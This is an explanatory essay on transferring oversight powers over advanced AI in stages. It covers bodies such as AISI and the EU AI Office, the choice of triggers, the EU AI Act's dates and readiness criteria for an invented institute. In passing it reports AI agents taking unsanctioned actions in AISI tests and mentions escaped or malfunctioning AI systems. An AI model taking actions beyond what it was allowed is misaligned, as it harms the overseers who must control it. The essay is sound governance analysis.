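# Phased transfer of authority over advanced AI: setting the conditions for moving from one stage of oversight to the next

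## What it means to transfer oversight authority in stages

Phased transfer of authority gives an organisation power over advanced AI in steps. The organisation is usually an oversight body, meaning one with a recognised role in checking or constraining those who develop or use advanced AI. Examples include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing laboratory that dates from 2023, and a committee that a company creates to watch its own managers. The organisation starts with a few powers and gains others in later stages. A stage is a period in which named holders have a fixed set of powers. A transition condition is something that must be true before the next stage begins. The trigger is what legally starts that stage, and it can be a date, an event, a test result or a decision by someone with the right to make it.

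Staged transfers of authority come up in three settings. Inside a company, control of the board can pass gradually from investors to people with no financial stake in the firm, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust provides. Governments can give inspection powers to an international body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. People can also hand tasks and decisions to AI systems. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four steps for this, from agents that only recommend to agents that act alone within audited limits.

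### The powers an oversight body can hold

The weakest power is to be informed. Developers tell the body about a planned training run, a dangerous capability or an accident, but the body can do little with the news except pass it on. How useful this power is depends on details such as the reporting deadline. In November 2026 a panel advising California's governor proposed cutting the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A body that hears of an escaped AI agent two weeks later can investigate but can no longer help contain it.

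The next stage is testing by consent, which is how AISI works. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access. Anthropic could have refused AISI access but granted it, and AISI released its findings six days after the announcement.

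A body with the third power can compel tests and information, so a developer who refuses breaks the law. Under the EU AI Act, a maker of general-purpose models that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). The fourth power is to set standards by deciding what counts as safe enough and what evidence a developer has to provide. A test result has no consequence until someone decides which results are acceptable, and the Californian panel wants the state to decide this instead of the companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

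The fifth power, to block or suspend, lets its holder refuse a release, halt a training run or take a running system off the market. The power to appoint and remove the people who decide ranks above it, because someone with that power can lose the argument over one release and still change who makes all the later decisions.

The order is only rough, because a body can hold a high power without the ones below it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Secretary issued an export-control directive ordering the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). According to the University of Surrey, Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and users in allied countries had no access until the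 controls ended on 1 July. A drafter who looks only at bodies with "AI" in their names will miss officials such as the Commerce Secretary who also hold power over AI.

### Formal and exercised authority

A body can also hold a legal power but control very little with it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real (or exercised) authority, effective control over the decision. Whether a body with formal authority also has real authority depends on the information it has.

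Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who proposes projects. With probability E the principal learns what each project is worth, and with probability e the agent does. Learning costs both of them effort. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. An uninformed principal accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, because choosing blind might turn out worse, and on average she gets αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

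E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

The second term is the value of rubber-stamping. If the principal is an oversight body that understands 10 percent of cases (E = 0.1) and the agent is a developer that understands 90 percent (e = 0.9), the body uses its own judgement in 10 percent of cases and rubber-stamps the developer's proposal in 81 percent, although the law assigns every decision to the body. In the other 9 percent, neither understands the case and nothing goes ahead.

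The analogy is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's preferred project does the principal at least some good, whereas an AI release might do great harm. An oversight body that fears harm and knows little may therefore refuse every release instead of approving every one. Its decisions would still not depend on the model under review.

Overload and urgency shift exercised authority further towards the better-informed side, in the model and apparently in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate systems before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's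 capacity. The same law would therefore have less effect if CAISI had ten evaluators than if it had three hundred.

An oversight body can also have influence without formal authority. AISI has no formal power over any developer, yet security experts widely cited its findings on Mythos. This kind of influence has limits. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI's assessment differs from the company's. Disagreement is the hard case because a company that already shares AISI's view doesn't need a regulator to make it act.

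### Duties, new powers and transfers

People use the word "phase" for three different events: a duty on developers starts to apply, a body gains a new power, or a power moves from one holder to another. The EU AI Act separated the first two by a year. Makers of general-purpose models came under its duties in August 2025, but the AI Office could not compel them to comply until August 2026. CalMatters reported a small example of the third among the Californian panel's proposals. State officials might take over from AI companies the job of choosing which auditor evaluates which company. The companies would then be the outgoing holder of that power, and the state would be the receiving body.

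When only a duty starts, developers' obligations change, but no one gains or loses a power. When a body gains a power that nobody had before, it has no predecessor's files, trained staff or unfinished cases to take over. When a power passes from one body to another, the outgoing holder may resist giving it up, stop using it too early or keep using it alongside the receiving body.

New powers and transfers can follow one another. For example, a hypothetical country could set up a national testing institute by law and give it powers in three stages.

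| Stage of the invented institute | What the institute can do | Who holds the other powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advise | Receive notice of planned releases; test models if the company agrees; publish advice | Companies decide on access and release. The minister sets standards and can suspend a release. Nobody can compel a test. |
| 2. Compel | All of the above, and order tests, documents and access to models | Companies decide on release. The minister sets standards and can suspend a release. |
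| 3. Block | All of the above, and delay, refuse or suspend a release | Companies decide whether to propose a release. The minister sets standards. |

The move from stage 1 to stage 2 creates a new power. The move from stage 2 to stage 3 transfers the minister's right to suspend a release to the hypothetical institute, in a wider form. Shareholders appoint the companies' directors throughout, so the institute never gains the highest power. The minister appoints the institute's head at every stage, and so keeps some indirect influence over the power to block releases after giving it up.

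The invented institute also gets the power to block but not to set standards. British MPs recommended a similar split for the United Kingdom, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a regulator would enforce those decisions.

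### Capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks

A staged transfer changes who makes decisions about advanced AI, which AI companies' existing safety frameworks do not do. These frameworks list capabilities that trigger a response when a model shows them, such as stricter safeguards, a report to a governance body or a halt to development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls them tripwire capabilities. For example, a framework might require stronger protection against theft once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The company still runs the test, interprets the result and judges whether the new protection is adequate.

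Developers told a committee of British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the companies apply different thresholds and each judges for itself whether it has met them, the Society for Computers & Law reports. The thresholds can also be vague. In September 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse found that Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model at its AI Safety Level 4, though the company expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named its benchmarks but not the scores that would trigger a response. A condition for moving between oversight stages can be vague in the same ways if it doesn't specify the relevant capabilities or the scores that count.

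The distinction is sometimes unclear. Some frameworks provide for telling a government that a model has crossed a threshold, which informs an outside body but gives it no new powers. A legislature could also use the companies' tests in its own rules. For example, the law establishing the hypothetical institute might start stage 2 once any model passes a specified test of hacking skill that companies already run, so that the result would change who can demand access.

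### Why powers to obtain information come before powers to block

In the Aghion and Tirole model, a right to decide adds little for a principal who seldom knows enough to use it. Powers to obtain information therefore help an oversight body exercise the authority it formally holds. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that without visibility into a company's work, officials might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model existed until after the company had trained and released it. At a minimum, the paper calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and for protection of whistleblowers. Its further options include third-party audits and resident inspectors like those used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

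Belfield's path for domestic regulation follows this order on two tracks. On the first, a company notifies the government of a large training run, later has to submit a risk assessment, and may eventually need approval before starting the run. On the second, companies share the results of their own safety tests, independent bodies then run tests with structured access to the model, and eventually a regulator decides whether the model can be released. A refusal at the end of either track would rest on evidence from the earlier steps. The EU AI Act applies a similar order within a single case. The AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents it has already obtained are insufficient (European Commission, *Article 92*). If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Office can then demand mitigation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*).

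Hastings-Woodhouse applies the idea to thresholds, in a plan for a hypothetical AI project under US government control. The level of capability that staff must report should be well below the level at which work must stop. Project leaders would then learn of a danger while they still had time to decide how to respond.

Once an oversight body can block releases, voluntary information sharing may not be enough. Aghion and Tirole show that when an agent's interests differ enough from his principal's, he may tell her less if she has the right to overrule him, because he worries about what she will do with the information. When their interests are close, her authority can encourage him to share more. A developer with a valuable release at stake is probably closer to the first case. If Britain gave AISI the power to block releases but not to compel access, some of the companies that now let it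 test their models would have a reason to stop. One remedy is to make access compulsory. The British committee's plan offers another, perhaps unintentionally, by keeping AISI separate from the new regulator. The people asking for access would then not be the ones who could refuse a release.

Emergency shutdown powers are an exception. They can reasonably exist from the first day, because officials do not have to understand a model in depth to see that it is attacking a bank. The shutdown order proposed in California would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. In the invented country, the minister has a similar power from stage 1.

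### Reasons for staging and what it costs

The most common argument for transferring authority in stages is that the receiving body is not ready for all of it. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, lists weak technical capacity among the reasons why full regulation cannot be introduced at once, along with industry resistance, low public concern before a crisis, and the weak legitimacy of rules made before consultation. Under its plan, agencies would build skill by doing the work, starting with low-risk pilots in town and city governments. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it. The skills a body learns in one stage may also differ from those it needs in the next. For example, an institute that spends years testing models with developers' consent learns a great deal about models but presumably not much about defending a refusal in court.

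Ignorance about which powers are right is a separate reason to transfer authority in stages. When the UK government founded AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that the first step was to understand the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which would then inform regulation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* connects this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, the difficulty of choosing good legal categories for a new technology before anyone fully understands its effects. A wrong choice can cause serious problems once it is in statute. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. The example supports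 starting with modest commitments, but it also shows that repeated revision can fail to keep up with the technology.

Transferring authority in stages can also make consent easier to obtain, since a company or government that would never give up a power outright may agree to a small first step. Belfield is hopeful about where such steps lead because he expects existing structures to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. Proportion is another reason for stages, since on his path the duties on each track grow as the systems become more capable and the risks rise.

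The British record gives that hope only limited support. AISI has tested by consent since 2023. In July 2026 it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across 122 test runs and identified no real-world harm. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister defended the voluntary system in August but declined to rule out legislation. In November the MPs' committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models and any power to restrict or halt their deployment. At the end of that month, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister was still offering AISI's evaluations to companies. Britain never enacted a second stage, so this is not a failed staged transfer, but it does show how long a country can stay at the first stage when no law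 provides for another.

The main drawback of staging is that the overseer has only weak powers for a long time, which matters more the faster the technology advances. If *The Closing Window* is right that governments can lose the ability to restrain AI, a power granted late may no longer work. The other drawback is that the conditions for moving to the next stage may never be met. This can happen because a key term is never defined. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. A conflict of interest can also block the transfer. If the invented institute could enter stage 3 only with fifty qualified evaluators, and the minister who stood to lose the blocking power also set the institute's budget, the minister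 could postpone the transfer indefinitely by doing nothing.

Transferring all the powers on one day avoids both problems. Everyone knows who holds which powers, and the receiving body doesn't have to wait for an outgoing holder to release the next one. The British committee's proposal comes close to this. It would create a new regulator able to require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had also called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The drawback is that the new body has to exercise difficult powers before it has practised with easier ones, and a mistake in the statute takes effect everywhere at once.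 An understaffed regulator with full powers from its first day would be in the position of the uninformed principal, approving or refusing releases it had not understood.

Whether stages help therefore depends on what is holding up the transfer. If the receiving body lacks people and methods, stages give it time to acquire them, provided that somebody pays for them. If the only obstacle is the current holder's objection, stages without a deadline let the holder delay the transfer indefinitely. In that case, a drafter should insist at least on a long-stop date, when the next stage begins or a decision is due even if the conditions have not been met.

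## Choosing what triggers the transfer

A long-stop date limits delay, but a drafter still has to decide what should normally start the next stage. The options are a fixed date, an event outside the parties' control, a condition that someone tests, and a decision left to an official's discretion. Each has weaknesses, so many clauses combine them.

### Four triggers and their weaknesses

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to plan for. Companies know when their documents have to be ready, and the receiving body knows when it needs its staff. According to Mondaq, Ireland announced in September 2025 that it would have a National AI Office by 2 August 2026, when most of the EU AI Act was due to apply. But the date arrives whether or not the receiving body is ready. Nobody can manipulate whether a date has arrived, though opponents can lobby the legislature to move it.

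If the trigger is an outside event, such as a serious accident or the ratification of a treaty, a new power can take effect when a change has made it necessary or acceptable. But drafters cannot predict when the event will happen, and it may never happen. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coordinating solar geoengineering, gives the example of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The treaty's network of more than 300 monitoring stations identified all six North Korean tests. However, the treaty has never entered into force because key states have not ratified it, so its inspectors have no right to visit a suspected test site. Some events can also be manipulated. If an AI accident counts only once the company has reported it, the company can postpone the transfer by calling the accident a malfunction.

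A tested condition directly addresses the reason for waiting. If the hypothetical institute is waiting because it has too few evaluators, the condition can be that it has enough. However, the minister can block hiring through the budget, and an institute eager for power can hire weak candidates to meet the number. Better criteria reduce both problems, but a condition on its own may never be met.

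A discretionary decision lets an official or legislature choose the timing and take account of things the drafter did not foresee. It is the hardest trigger to plan for, since the decision-maker may have no duty to decide at all. Anyone who wants to speed up or block the transfer also knows whom to lobby. A vague condition has the same drawbacks. If stage 3 starts when the institute is "adequately prepared", whoever interprets "adequately" has discretion over when it starts.

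| Trigger | Can people plan for it? | How someone could manipulate it | Main timing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Yes, unless the legislature moves it | Lobby for a postponement | Too early, if the body is not ready |
| Outside event | Rarely | Hide, rename or report late | Too late or never |
| Tested condition | Partly, if progress is public | Withhold resources, or game the test | Never, or too early if the test is poor |
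| Discretionary decision | Hardly | Lobby the decision-maker, who can also simply do nothing | Any of these, depending on the decision-maker's interests |

### Combining triggers

Suppose a clause sets a date, month 18, and a condition that the body receiving the power must meet. Under "the earlier of", the stage starts at whichever comes first. If the body meets the condition at month 10, the stage starts then, and if it never does, the stage still starts at month 18. The condition can only bring the start forward, so an opponent who obstructs it can delay the start only until month 18. However, the body may receive the power before it is ready.

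Under a "later of" rule, the stage starts only once the body has met the condition and month 18 has arrived. If the body meets the condition at month 10, the stage starts at month 18. If it meets the condition at month 30, the stage starts then, and if it never does, the stage never starts. This rule protects against a premature transfer, but it lets an opponent who controls the condition block the transfer permanently.

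A long-stop date can be added to any condition. The next stage can begin automatically on that date, which is the same as saying it begins on "the earlier of" that date and the day the condition is met. The date may instead just require a decision, such as a vote. This is weaker, because the answer may be no, but someone has to give that answer in public, and the transfer cannot lapse because nobody acted.

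### Contingent control in economic theory

Economists have studied a similar choice in company finance. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, model an entrepreneur who has a project but no money and an investor who can fund it. The investor cares only about the financial return, while the entrepreneur also cares about private benefits, such as the satisfaction of running the firm. After the investment, circumstances turn out well or badly, and someone has to decide what to do, such as whether to expand the firm or sell it. The parties cannot describe every circumstance in terms that a court could enforce, so the contract cannot prescribe that decision and can only specify who will make it.

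If one party's interests always favour the action with the largest total benefit, that party should have control throughout, provided the investor can still expect to recover his money. Control is harder to assign when the entrepreneur would choose well in good times and badly in bad times, and the investor the reverse. It should then depend on whether times are good or bad. A court cannot observe that directly, so the contract has to use a signal that is correlated with it and that the court can verify. Debt works roughly this way. The entrepreneur runs the firm as long as she pays, and a missed payment, which is easy to prove, gives the creditors control. The stronger the correlation, the closer contingent control comes to the best achievable outcome.

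The signal that triggers a transfer must show whether the oversight body would use its new power well, and it must be verifiable. These two requirements often conflict. A court can count an institute's evaluators, but their number is weak evidence of their judgement, which matters more and would be hard for a court to verify.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how much the quality of the signal matters. Let p be the probability that the institute is ready, W the cost of withholding the power from a ready institute, and H the harm from giving it to an unready one. The signal appears with probability r if the institute is ready and with probability f if it is not. The expected losses are:

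- never transferring the power: pW
- transferring it at once: (1 − p)H
- transferring it on the signal: p(1 − r)W + (1 − p)fH

If p = 0.5, W = 10 and H = 30, the expected loss is 5 if the power is never transferred and 15 if it is transferred at once. Making the transfer contingent on a good signal (r = 0.9, f = 0.1) lowers the expected loss to 2. With a poor signal (r = 0.6, f = 0.5), the expected loss is 9.5, so a condition that is easy to verify but barely related to readiness can do more harm than never transferring the power.

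Investors write contracts of this type in practice. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examined 213 investments that 14 venture-capital firms made in 119 companies. The contracts allocated rights to cash, votes, board seats and the proceeds of a liquidation separately, and often made them depend on observable measures of performance. These included financial measures, such as profit, and non-financial ones, such as a product passing a test or winning a regulator's approval. In general, the investors got full control if the company did badly, and the entrepreneur kept or gained more control as it did better. If it did very well, the investors kept their claim to the cash but gave up most of their control.

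This is good evidence that contingent control is workable, since experienced parties chose it with their own money at stake. It is weaker evidence that contingent control produces better decisions, because the study describes contracts and does not compare similar companies with and without them. Venture capital also has advantages that AI oversight lacks. Both sides care about profit, and accountants can check it. Both sides also sign the contract and can sue over it, while the public, which would bear much of the harm from a bad transfer of oversight, usually can't. The closest parallel within AI companies is at Anthropic, which has used funding milestones in transferring control of its board.

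### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the largest existing experiment with triggers in AI law, began with fixed dates only. As the previous section noted, the duties on makers of general-purpose models started a year before the AI Office could enforce them. The gap is easy to miss in the text because a drafter can delay a power just by leaving it out of a list. Article 113 of the *EU AI Act* set 2 August 2025 as the start date for the chapter containing those duties and for the chapter on penalties, except Article 101, which covers fines on makers of general-purpose models. It did not list the chapter containing the AI Office's powers to evaluate models and demand corrective measures, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applied to that chapter.

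This date did not change. The Brussels Times reported that by then the AI Office had appointed a lead scientific adviser, a supporting panel of 60 independent experts had met for the first time, and the Commission had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The year's gap gave the Office time to prepare but left a year without enforcement. These preparations do not show that the Office can evaluate an advanced model, and the Act never required the Office to show this before receiving its powers.

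The dates for high-risk systems did not hold. The Act's main requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026 for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. These requirements are duties on companies rather than powers for an oversight body, but the choice of trigger is the same. Companies were expecting harmonised standards, which translate the legal requirements into technical ones, and the standards were late. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

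In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a conditional start as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission would first adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would start six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for systems in products. With or without a decision, they would start no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

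The condition could only have made the rules start sooner than those dates. For stand-alone systems, a decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date. Even if the Commission had adopted its decision on the day the amended law took effect, in July 2026, the rules would have started only about ten months before the long-stop date. To allow for that earlier start, companies would have had to accept a start date that could be as little as six months away.

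The condition also gave the Commission wide discretion. Under the proposal, the measures "may include" standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines, but there was no test of when they would be adequate and no deadline for the Commission's decision. In Aghion and Bolton's terms, a court could verify that the Commission had adopted a decision, but it could not easily verify the state of affairs that the decision was supposed to track. The Commission made no impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical and left no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But a fixed start date was clearly one such option, since the legislators later chose it.

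There was a reasonable case for the conditional start. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's guide, explained that it would prevent a gap in which companies had to comply before the technical standards existed. Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* described its purpose as flexibility. But William Fry's guide also said that nobody knew when the standards would be in place or when the decision would come, and it advised clients to keep preparing for the existing rules. Companies that followed this advice gained little from the flexibility.

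Both legislative bodies removed the condition. On 13 March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, accepted the delay but set fixed dates, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Five days later two parliamentary committees adopted a joint report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) reports that the committees rejected the conditional start because it created unacceptable uncertainty. The full Parliament also wanted fixed dates, for predictability and legal certainty, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026).

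The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), starts the rules on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems in products. These were the latest possible start dates in the proposal and are now the only ones. The rules no longer depend on the supporting measures being ready. Instead, a recital, which explains the law but is not binding, says that the Commission should have the measures in place in due time, to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. Some of the measures have their own deadlines, including guidelines for makers of regulated products, due by 1 August 2027. If the standards are late again, the rules will start without them unless the legislators intervene.

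Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains the case for the delay, which is that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), noted concerns about whether the omnibus could simplify the rules while ensuring fundamental rights, and a risk that it would upset the compromise behind the original law. The delay also has a lasting effect. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later units of the same type and model. Only systems intended for public authorities have to comply regardless, by 2 August 2030. Moving the date by 16 months therefore exempts many systems that companies release during those months, and gives companies a reason to release before the rules start.

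A fixed date makes the process predictable only if people believe that the legislature will keep to it, and here the legislators were still changing the dates. Mondaq noted in January 2026 that companies were starting the year without knowing whether they would get the extra time. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old date for stand-alone systems. Now that the legislators have moved the date once, companies may reasonably expect them to do so again, and some may put off preparing.

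The legislators were probably right to remove this condition, which added a lot of uncertainty for a small gain, but that doesn't show that fixed dates are better in general. The Commission could have proposed a more precise condition, such as the publication of a named list of standards in the EU's Official Journal, which any court could check. Companies could also have followed the progress of each standard and estimated the start date.

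The same regulation widened the AI Office's authority over AI systems but did not make the new powers conditional on the Office having enough staff. The Commission's proposal had estimated that the tasks as proposed would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed internally. A recital in the adopted text says the Commission should allocate adequate resources.

### Criteria instead of calendars

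Yahav and colleagues propose the opposite approach for solar geoengineering, which, in the form they discuss, would put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Their four phases would be "criteria-gated, not calendar-gated", and failure in any phase would halt progress until someone corrected the deficiency.

Phase 1 consists of tiny trials that check the particles and the measuring instruments. In phase 2, two or three states release tagged particles and try to recover and identify each other's. They succeed if the tags survive in the stratosphere and correctly reveal who released the particles. In phase 3, more states join and rehearse how the institutions will work. One participant deliberately breaks its agreed limit, by an amount announced in advance, to test whether the others can detect the breach, trace it and respond. Phase 4, which might measurably affect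 the climate, requires that every earlier phase has been shown to be safe and that an authority can coordinate work on that scale. By then the operator should also have its charter, staff and funding.

The paper's four authors have an interest in the outcome, since three work at Stardust, a company researching the technology, and the fourth consults for it, although the paper calls deployment premature. The proposal is also untested. Even so, its phases are more useful to a drafter than a list of dates, because phases 2 and 3 describe what the participants have to demonstrate.

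AI proposals often set only dates for moving from one stage to the next. *The Last Vote* divides its plan into four phases, which begin at months 0, 24, 48 and 72. In the second phase, safety committees gain the power to demand design changes or shut systems down. The plan schedules the work of training evaluators and developing standard assessment methods for the same phase, so the committees could receive their powers before they have qualified evaluators or standard methods. The paper predicts that the framework will be measurably effective by the end of this phase, but it doesn't make the third phase depend on that. Turning the prediction into a condition would require a measure of effectiveness and someone to apply it.

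Yet a drafter should not simply copy the geoengineering rule into AI oversight. Failing the criteria stops the risky activity in a geoengineering trial, but when an oversight body fails its criteria, it stops gaining power while companies go on developing and releasing models. Halting until the criteria are met is therefore cautious for geoengineering but may be reckless for AI oversight. It suits transfers that increase risk, such as giving an AI system permission to act without human approval. For transfers that restrain risk, the criteria need a long-stop date, or some other power must be able to contain the danger in the meantime.

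### A trigger clause for the invented institute

The law setting up the invented institute could combine the triggers in this way:

> Stage 2 begins when the certifier declares the stage 2 conditions met, or at month 18, whichever is earlier. Stage 3 begins only when the certifier declares the stage 3 conditions met, and not before month 24. If the certifier has not done so by month 48, the legislature shall vote on whether stage 3 begins.

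| What the certifier does in the invented example | Stage 2 begins | Stage 3 begins |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies stage 2 at month 10 and stage 3 at month 20 | Month 10 | Month 24 |
| Never certifies stage 2, but certifies stage 3 at month 30 | Month 18 | Month 30 |
| Certifies neither stage | Month 18 | Only if the legislature votes for it at month 48 |

The two stages have different triggers because starting each one at the wrong time does different harm. If the invented institute gets its stage 2 power to compel tests and information too early, it may waste companies' time with poor questions or fail to protect their secrets. Better security and a right of appeal can limit these harms. If it gets the power too late, nobody can compel a test in the meantime, and the institute falls behind in the knowledge it needs for stage 3. An automatic start to stage 2 is therefore reasonable.

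In stage 3, an unready institute could make a legally binding decision to block a useful product or approve a dangerous one. Delaying stage 3 is also less dangerous than delaying stage 2, since the minister can still suspend a release. This argument depends on the minister being willing and able to do so. If the minister never used the power, the case for starting stage 3 automatically would be much stronger.

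The clause still doesn't define when month 1 begins. If the clock starts when the minister appoints the institute's head, the minister can delay everything by not appointing anyone, so it should start on the day the law enters into force. The floor at month 24 may also give the institute too little experience before stage 3. If stage 2 begins automatically at month 18, the institute could enter stage 3 after only six months of using its new powers. To ensure a year's practice, the clause could read "not before month 24, nor earlier than 12 months after stage 2 begins".

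The law should say whether the certifier can still open stage 3 after the legislature has voted no. The certifier probably should be able to, because the institute may improve. The law should also say what happens if the legislature never votes, since opponents could otherwise block the transfer by keeping the vote off the agenda. One solution is for stage 3 to begin 90 days after the deadline unless the legislature has voted against it.

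### What a delay costs

A delay of 18 months may be long in AI, even if it sounds short in legislation. One rough way to measure it is by the length of task that AI systems can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every T months, a delay of d months multiplies it by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of four months, an 18-month delay multiplies it by about 23. If an AI system could manage a one-hour task when the invented law took effect, its successor could manage a task of about 23 hours, or roughly three working days, by the time stage 2 started automatically.

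The same assumption gives 6 doublings, or 64-fold growth, by month 24. By month 48 it gives 12 doublings, or about 4,100-fold growth, which would turn the one-hour task into about two years of full-time work. The EU's 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems is long enough for 4 doublings, or 16-fold growth, although many of those systems are far from the most advanced and may improve at a different rate.

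The trend is uncertain. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, with faster growth towards the end of the period. With a seven-month doubling time, an 18-month delay means about sixfold growth instead of 23-fold. A few fast years may also be a poor guide to the next four, because limits on chips, money or data could slow growth, and AI's contribution to research could speed it up.

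The measure is also open to doubt. A system counts as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds about half the time, which is far too unreliable for many jobs. The tasks come mostly from software and related technical work, with clear goals and results that are easy to score. Few would take a person more than a day or two, so estimates for the strongest systems are based on little evidence. A 23-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean a 23-fold increase in danger, because some dangers may depend on a single skill that appears suddenly, and others may hardly depend on task length.

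The calculation is therefore better for comparing delays than for forecasting what AI will do. If capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows more each month than the month before, so adding six months to a long wait allows more growth than adding six months to a short one. The growth also means that a staffing level or a test that suited the models of month 1 may be out of date by month 24. An institute could then meet every condition in the law without being able to assess current models.

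## Writing readiness criteria that can be tested

One way to keep a criterion current is to tie it to the models on the market at the time of the test. "The institute can assess the three most capable models of the past six months" gets harder to meet as AI improves, whereas "the institute has assessed model X" will mean little in two years. A criterion also has to be specific enough that two people who disagree about the transfer can agree on whether the institute has met it. They need to know what will be measured, which result counts as a pass, what evidence will prove it and how old that evidence can be.

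### What the criteria test

Some criteria test the body receiving authority, some test the AI systems, and others test surrounding conditions, such as whether inspectors can detect cheating and whether the public consents. The table gives suggested wordings, with invented numbers, for stage 3, when the invented institute would gain the power to block releases.

| What the criterion tests | Vague wording | Testable wording | Evidence |
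|---|---|---|---|
| Body: staff | "Adequate staff" | 40 evaluators have worked there for six months and have finished four assessments within the same 30 days | Payroll records and dated reports |
| Body: expertise | "Sufficient expertise" | In blind tests, the institute finds a planted capability in 59 models out of 59 and raises at most two false alarms on 59 clean ones | A sealed list of the planted models, which an outside team opens afterwards |
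| Body: access | "Appropriate access to models" | Every company on a published list met the last two requests for access within ten days | Requests and access logs |
| Body: legal powers | "Necessary powers" | The law sets penalties for defying a refusal, and a court is ready to hear appeals | The statute and the court's rules |
| Body: funding | "Secure funding" | The legislature has approved a three-year budget that the minister cannot cut | The budget act |
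| Body: independence | "Operational independence" | The head has a fixed term and can lose the job only for listed misconduct; no evaluator owns shares in a developer | The statute and a yearly audit of shareholdings |
| AI systems: evaluations | "Reliable tests exist" | Two teams that separately test the same 20 models agree on at least 18 about whether the model crosses a listed threshold | Sealed reports from both teams |
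| AI systems: safety case | "Developers can show that models are safe" | Each listed developer has submitted a safety case for its latest model, and outside reviewers have no unanswered objection to its main claims | The safety cases and the reviewers' reports |
| Surroundings: verification | "Effective monitoring" | Inspectors find at least nine of ten undeclared training runs that an outside team stages | The outside team's log |
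| Surroundings: public consent | "Public support" | At least 60 percent support the transfer in two polls six months apart, with a question that the law fixes | Full results of both polls |

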